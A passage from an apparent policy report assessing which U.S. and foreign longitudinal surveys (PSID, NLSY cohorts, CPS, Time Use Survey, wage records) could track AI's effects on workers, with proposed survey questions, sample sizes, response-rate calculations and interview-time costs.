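| Did AI use rise between 2027 and 2029? | The same population in both waves | Compare first-time and experienced respondents separately |
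| Did the people who dropped out fare worse? | Remaining members, and a fresh sample limited to people who could have joined at the start | Ask recruits about their earlier job, and test how far refusals could change the answer |

New members become more useful for before-and-after comparisons the longer they stay. If employers start replacing accountants with AI in 2030, an accountant who joined in 2027 will have given two interviews before the change, and one who joins in 2031 will have given none. If a panel recruits additional workers exposed to AI only after an effect is visible, it will have no interviews with them from before the effect began.

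## Which long panels will cover the AI years, and what will they ask?

The panels already running have the best records from before AI. The largest new American panel will not begin until 2027, and its members were children when ChatGPT came out. Most of the AI questions proposed for federal surveys have not yet been adopted. The firmest plan is to ask a set of questions for two years in a survey that interviews each person once.

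### Panels with a record from before AI

The PSID is due to interview its families again in 2027. Researchers can assign exposure scores from its occupation codes, but they would need questions on AI to learn which workers in an occupation use it and whether an employer brought it in.

The study still depends mainly on the National Science Foundation, whose support for long social surveys has been in doubt before. Missing the 2027 interviews would do lasting damage, because every family would have the two-year gap in earnings that a skipped interview now leaves in a single family's record.

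The two older youth cohorts, the NLSY79 and the NLSY97, also have long work histories. PolicyRisk's *Shape the Future*, a summary of a federal notice, gives September 2025 to June 2026 as the dates of the latest NLSY97 round. The next NLSY79 round is planned for April to July 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Tracking Gen Y Careers*. Because its members are near retirement age, the NLSY79 is best suited to showing whether AI changes when people stop working.

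The household panels in Germany, Britain and Australia interview people every year, so a worker laid off in January 2026 would normally be asked about it that same year, rather than in 2027 as in the PSID. The Dutch LISS panel has surveyed its members online every month since 2007, so it could date a change in AI use or employment even more precisely.

The economists Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used the German panel's data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found no sizable harm to well-being or mental health. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so the result concerns older kinds of AI.

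### A cohort that has never worked without AI

In the 2020 budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to start planning a new youth cohort, the NLSY27. It will follow about 17,000 young people, nearly twice as many as the NLSY97 had at the start. According to the bureau's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), household screening begins in August 2027 and the first interviews follow that fall.

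The cohort's members will be people born between 2010 and 2015, a group of about 25.9 million who will be 11 to 16 at the end of 2026. The oldest will turn 22 in 2032 and the youngest in 2037, so the cohort can't show what happened to young workers in the first decade after ChatGPT.

Nor can researchers compare members' pay before and after AI arrived, since none of them had a career before it. They could compare the cohort with the NLSY97 at the same age, because the Bureau is reusing many of the old questions. Suppose that at 23, 84 percent of NLSY97 members who had studied subjects now exposed to AI had jobs, against 80 percent of the others. Suppose the figures in the new cohort are 75 and 77 percent. The change in the gap is

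(75 − 77) − (84 − 80) = −6 points.

The subtraction does not remove other changes in the market for particular subjects over 30 years. A programmer looking for work in 2004, soon after the dot-com crash, also faced an unusual market.

In its *Supporting Statement for National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 2027 Pretest*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers whether the PSID could be used instead of the NLSY27. It notes that the PSID's supplement for young adults has 2,595 participants aged 18 to 28, or about 240 for each year of age, compared with about 2,800 planned for the NLSY27. The Bureau also argues that a sample made up of the children of an earlier sample does not represent a specific age group well.

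A pretest of the new survey started on April 6, 2026, in nine areas, with a target of 800 youth interviews. The contractor, RTI International, soon had difficulty with the short questionnaire used to check whether a household has anyone of the right age. In *Non-substantive Change Request*, Dworak-Fisher (2026) cut the expected share of households completing it from 50 to 42 percent and asked to add 2,819 addresses to the original 13,439.

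With the revised figures, and the Bureau's assumptions for the later stages, the share of eligible young people who end up giving an interview is

0.42 × 0.749 × 0.859 = 27 percent.

The original assumptions gave 32 percent. If the first round needs as many addresses per interview as the revised pretest, reaching 17,000 people will take about 345,000 addresses, roughly 60,000 more than under the original assumptions. The actual number could be quite different, because the Bureau picked the pretest areas deliberately and will draw a national sample for the first round. But with nonresponse this high, the panel will rely heavily on weights even before anyone drops out.

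The plans for keeping members are more encouraging. Interviewers will contact them every one or two years. The Bureau will collect Social Security numbers to help find people who move, because it judged that contacting more relatives and friends instead would work less well. It will also let authorized researchers link the answers to other data in a restricted setting. If those data include earnings records, researchers could see what happened to some people who stopped answering.

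### The AI questions proposed for it

On June 17, 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published eight questions for the NLSY27. All respondents would report whether they had used generative AI for their job or schoolwork in the past year, how often, and whether they used it elsewhere. People with jobs would also describe their employer's attitude to AI (from "required or expected" to "formally prohibited"), say whether AI had changed their tasks, and predict its effect on their job prospects. Students would answer similar questions about their school and their prospects.

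It is not yet clear whether the first round will include the proposed AI questions. The proposal came ten weeks after the pretest began, too late to test the wording there. The Bureau's supporting statement says the survey may measure the role of technology in school and personal life and the importance of new technical skills at work, but it does not mention AI.

The questions would need some revision before the Bureau could use them for decades. If interviews are two years apart, a question about the past year would miss every other year. Students could answer that AI will have "no effect" on their job prospects, but the workers' version omits that answer, so the two groups' views would not be comparable. Someone with both a job and a college place would answer both versions.

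A larger gap concerns people who have lost a job, because only members with a job would be asked about their employer and tasks. A 24-year-old whose firm replaced her with software in 2034 could report any use of AI for her old job in the past year, but not whether AI had anything to do with losing it. Asking about the most recent job instead of the current one would fix part of this.

Even so, the NLSY27 would be the best source on whether people who use AI heavily at school go on to better or worse careers, something older panels can't show. Interviewers will first meet them in their teens, before most have chosen a college or an occupation.

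### Time diaries, monthly surveys and wage records

The American Time Use Survey asks people to account for everything they did over 24 hours. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed adding questions about AI, and it took comments until September 8 (*Proposed Information Collection; ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions*, 2026). The questions would run for two years from January 2027 and cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, how use differs between groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that in July the Bureau was still seeking clearance from the White House budget office.

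About 7,700 people took part in 2024, so two years would yield roughly 15,000 diaries. These could show, for example, whether AI users finish work earlier than other people in similar jobs, but not whether a person worked less after taking up AI, because each person keeps a diary only once.

The CPS could follow the same people for over a year, and several groups have asked for AI questions in it. ARI's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) called for an AI supplement with questions on entry-level work and training. It also called for increasing the sample, which the government last did in 2001. On March 6, Sen. Warner's office (2026) released a letter in which a bipartisan group of senators asked for AI questions in the CPS, the National Longitudinal Surveys and JOLTS, the Bureau's monthly survey of employers' hires, layoffs and vacancies.

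The senators pointed to a passage that Congress had attached to the 2026 budget. The text quoted in their letter, which is on the website of Sen. Young's office, "encourages BLS to evaluate" AI's impact on the economy but does not order it to. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had received the letter and was reviewing it.

The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted three questions for the monthly CPS: whether a person used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare people who used AI in January with those who didn't and see who still had a job in April, or a year later. But interviewers would ask the employer question only of people who use AI, so it would miss many displaced workers, as would the team-size question in the foundation's proposed yearly supplement.

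The foundation opposes the senators' idea of asking employers in JOLTS about the occupations and pay of the people they hire and lose. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month, and a longer form could reduce the number. The foundation would rather expand state wage records, which would give far larger samples for each occupation but a weak baseline. If most states began recording occupation in 2029, the files would include a bookkeeper's pay from 2022 but not her occupation that year. Using the records alone, researchers could not identify people who had already lost jobs exposed to AI.

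Congress is also considering a bill, introduced on April 30, that would have the Labor Department gather and publish data on AI use from government and business (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). Another, the AI DATA Act, would write the Time Use Survey, JOLTS and the National Longitudinal Surveys into law and add an AI supplement to a Census Bureau survey of businesses, according to Sen. Kelly's office (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on June 10, and the Senate sent it to committee.

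Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that federal questions on whether firms use AI are often yes-or-no, and that researchers cannot connect the answers to what happens to the firms' workers. A business supplement would help, but more detailed questions would solve only the first problem.

Funding may largely determine which panels cover the AI years and what they ask. The NLSY27's planning and pretest cost about $14 million in the 2025 fiscal year, before any of the 17,000 interviews. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* warns that cuts to the Bureau's funding are undermining its ability to provide reliable data. The Bureau is responsible for nearly all the surveys that these proposals would expand.

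### Which design suits which question

The table compares the main American options. The panels in Germany, Britain and Australia resemble the PSID but interview people yearly.

| Data | Size | Interviews | Work record from before ChatGPT | Links to other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID | 9,152 families in 2023 | Every two years, for life | Yes, back to 1968 for some families | Medicare claims |
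| NLSY27 (planned) | About 17,000 people | Every one or two years from 2027 | None | Allowed in a restricted setting |
| CPS with AI questions (proposed) | About 60,000 housing units | Eight in 16 months | None for households joining now | Social Security earnings, for some research |
| Time Use Survey with AI questions (planned) | About 7,700 people a year | One | None | The household's earlier CPS answers |
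| Wage records with occupation (proposed) | Nearly all employees | None; employers report quarterly | Earnings, but rarely occupation | Already official records |

EIG (2026) lists questions that policymakers need answered, including which workers are switching jobs and which are losing them and either getting stuck in unemployment or leaving the labor force. For people who already had careers in 2022, the PSID, the NLSY97 and the panels abroad are the best sources, because they can follow workers for years after a job loss and compare their pay with what they earned before. Of the American panels, the PSID is the strongest on how families cope. Its main weakness is its small sample, so findings about a single occupation will usually have to come from wage records.

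The NLSY27 is clearly better for studying people who start work in the 2030s. If three-quarters of its members still answer in 2035, when they will be 20 to 25, it will have about 12,750 respondents, twice as many as the earlier calculation needed to detect a four-point employment gap. Many will still be students, though, and the estimates will be less precise than a sample of that size would normally give.

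The CPS would be the fastest source and the best for dating a sudden rise in layoffs among AI users, but it would not show whether the people laid off ever recovered. The surveys cover people who entered work between 2023 and the early 2030s least well. These workers are too old for the NLSY27, they have no earlier career for comparison, and the PSID includes only a few of each age. Adding a new sample of them to an existing panel soon would be more useful than asking more questions of people the surveys already cover.

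### What one more module would cost

New questions make interviews longer, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has little interview time to spare. In response to comments on the Time Use Survey, the Bureau said that its budget did not allow a longer survey, and that the way to add questions is through a temporary module at the end, paid for by a sponsor. A temporary module suits a survey of how people spend their days but is a poor fit for a panel, where an answer becomes more useful each time staff repeat the question.

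If each question takes 15 seconds, the eight questions for the NLSY27 would take two minutes of a 90-minute interview, or about 570 hours in all for 17,000 people. In the foundation's yearly CPS supplement, a worker who uses AI would answer up to 20 questions, which would take five minutes, while one who doesn't would answer about seven. That difference could cause panel conditioning, with people reporting less AI use because they have learned that reporting it leads to more questions.

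For the PSID, four questions would probably be enough:

- whether the person has used AI at work since the last interview;
- when they started;
- whether their current or most recent employer used AI to do work that people in their job used to do;
- for anyone who has left a job, whether AI was part of the reason.

At 15 seconds each, the four questions would add one minute to the interview for a single adult and two minutes for a couple. The interview averaged 101 minutes in 2023. Across 9,152 families, the added time would total at most about 305 hours. Workers can't always know why their employer let them go, so answers to the last question would be weak evidence of cause. Answers to the first two would be more reliable, particularly if each partner answered for themselves.

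Waiting to ask would also weaken the data. People asked in 2027 when they first used AI at work would have to remember back about four years. By 2029 they would have to remember back about six, and some of those who lost jobs in between would no longer be answering the survey.
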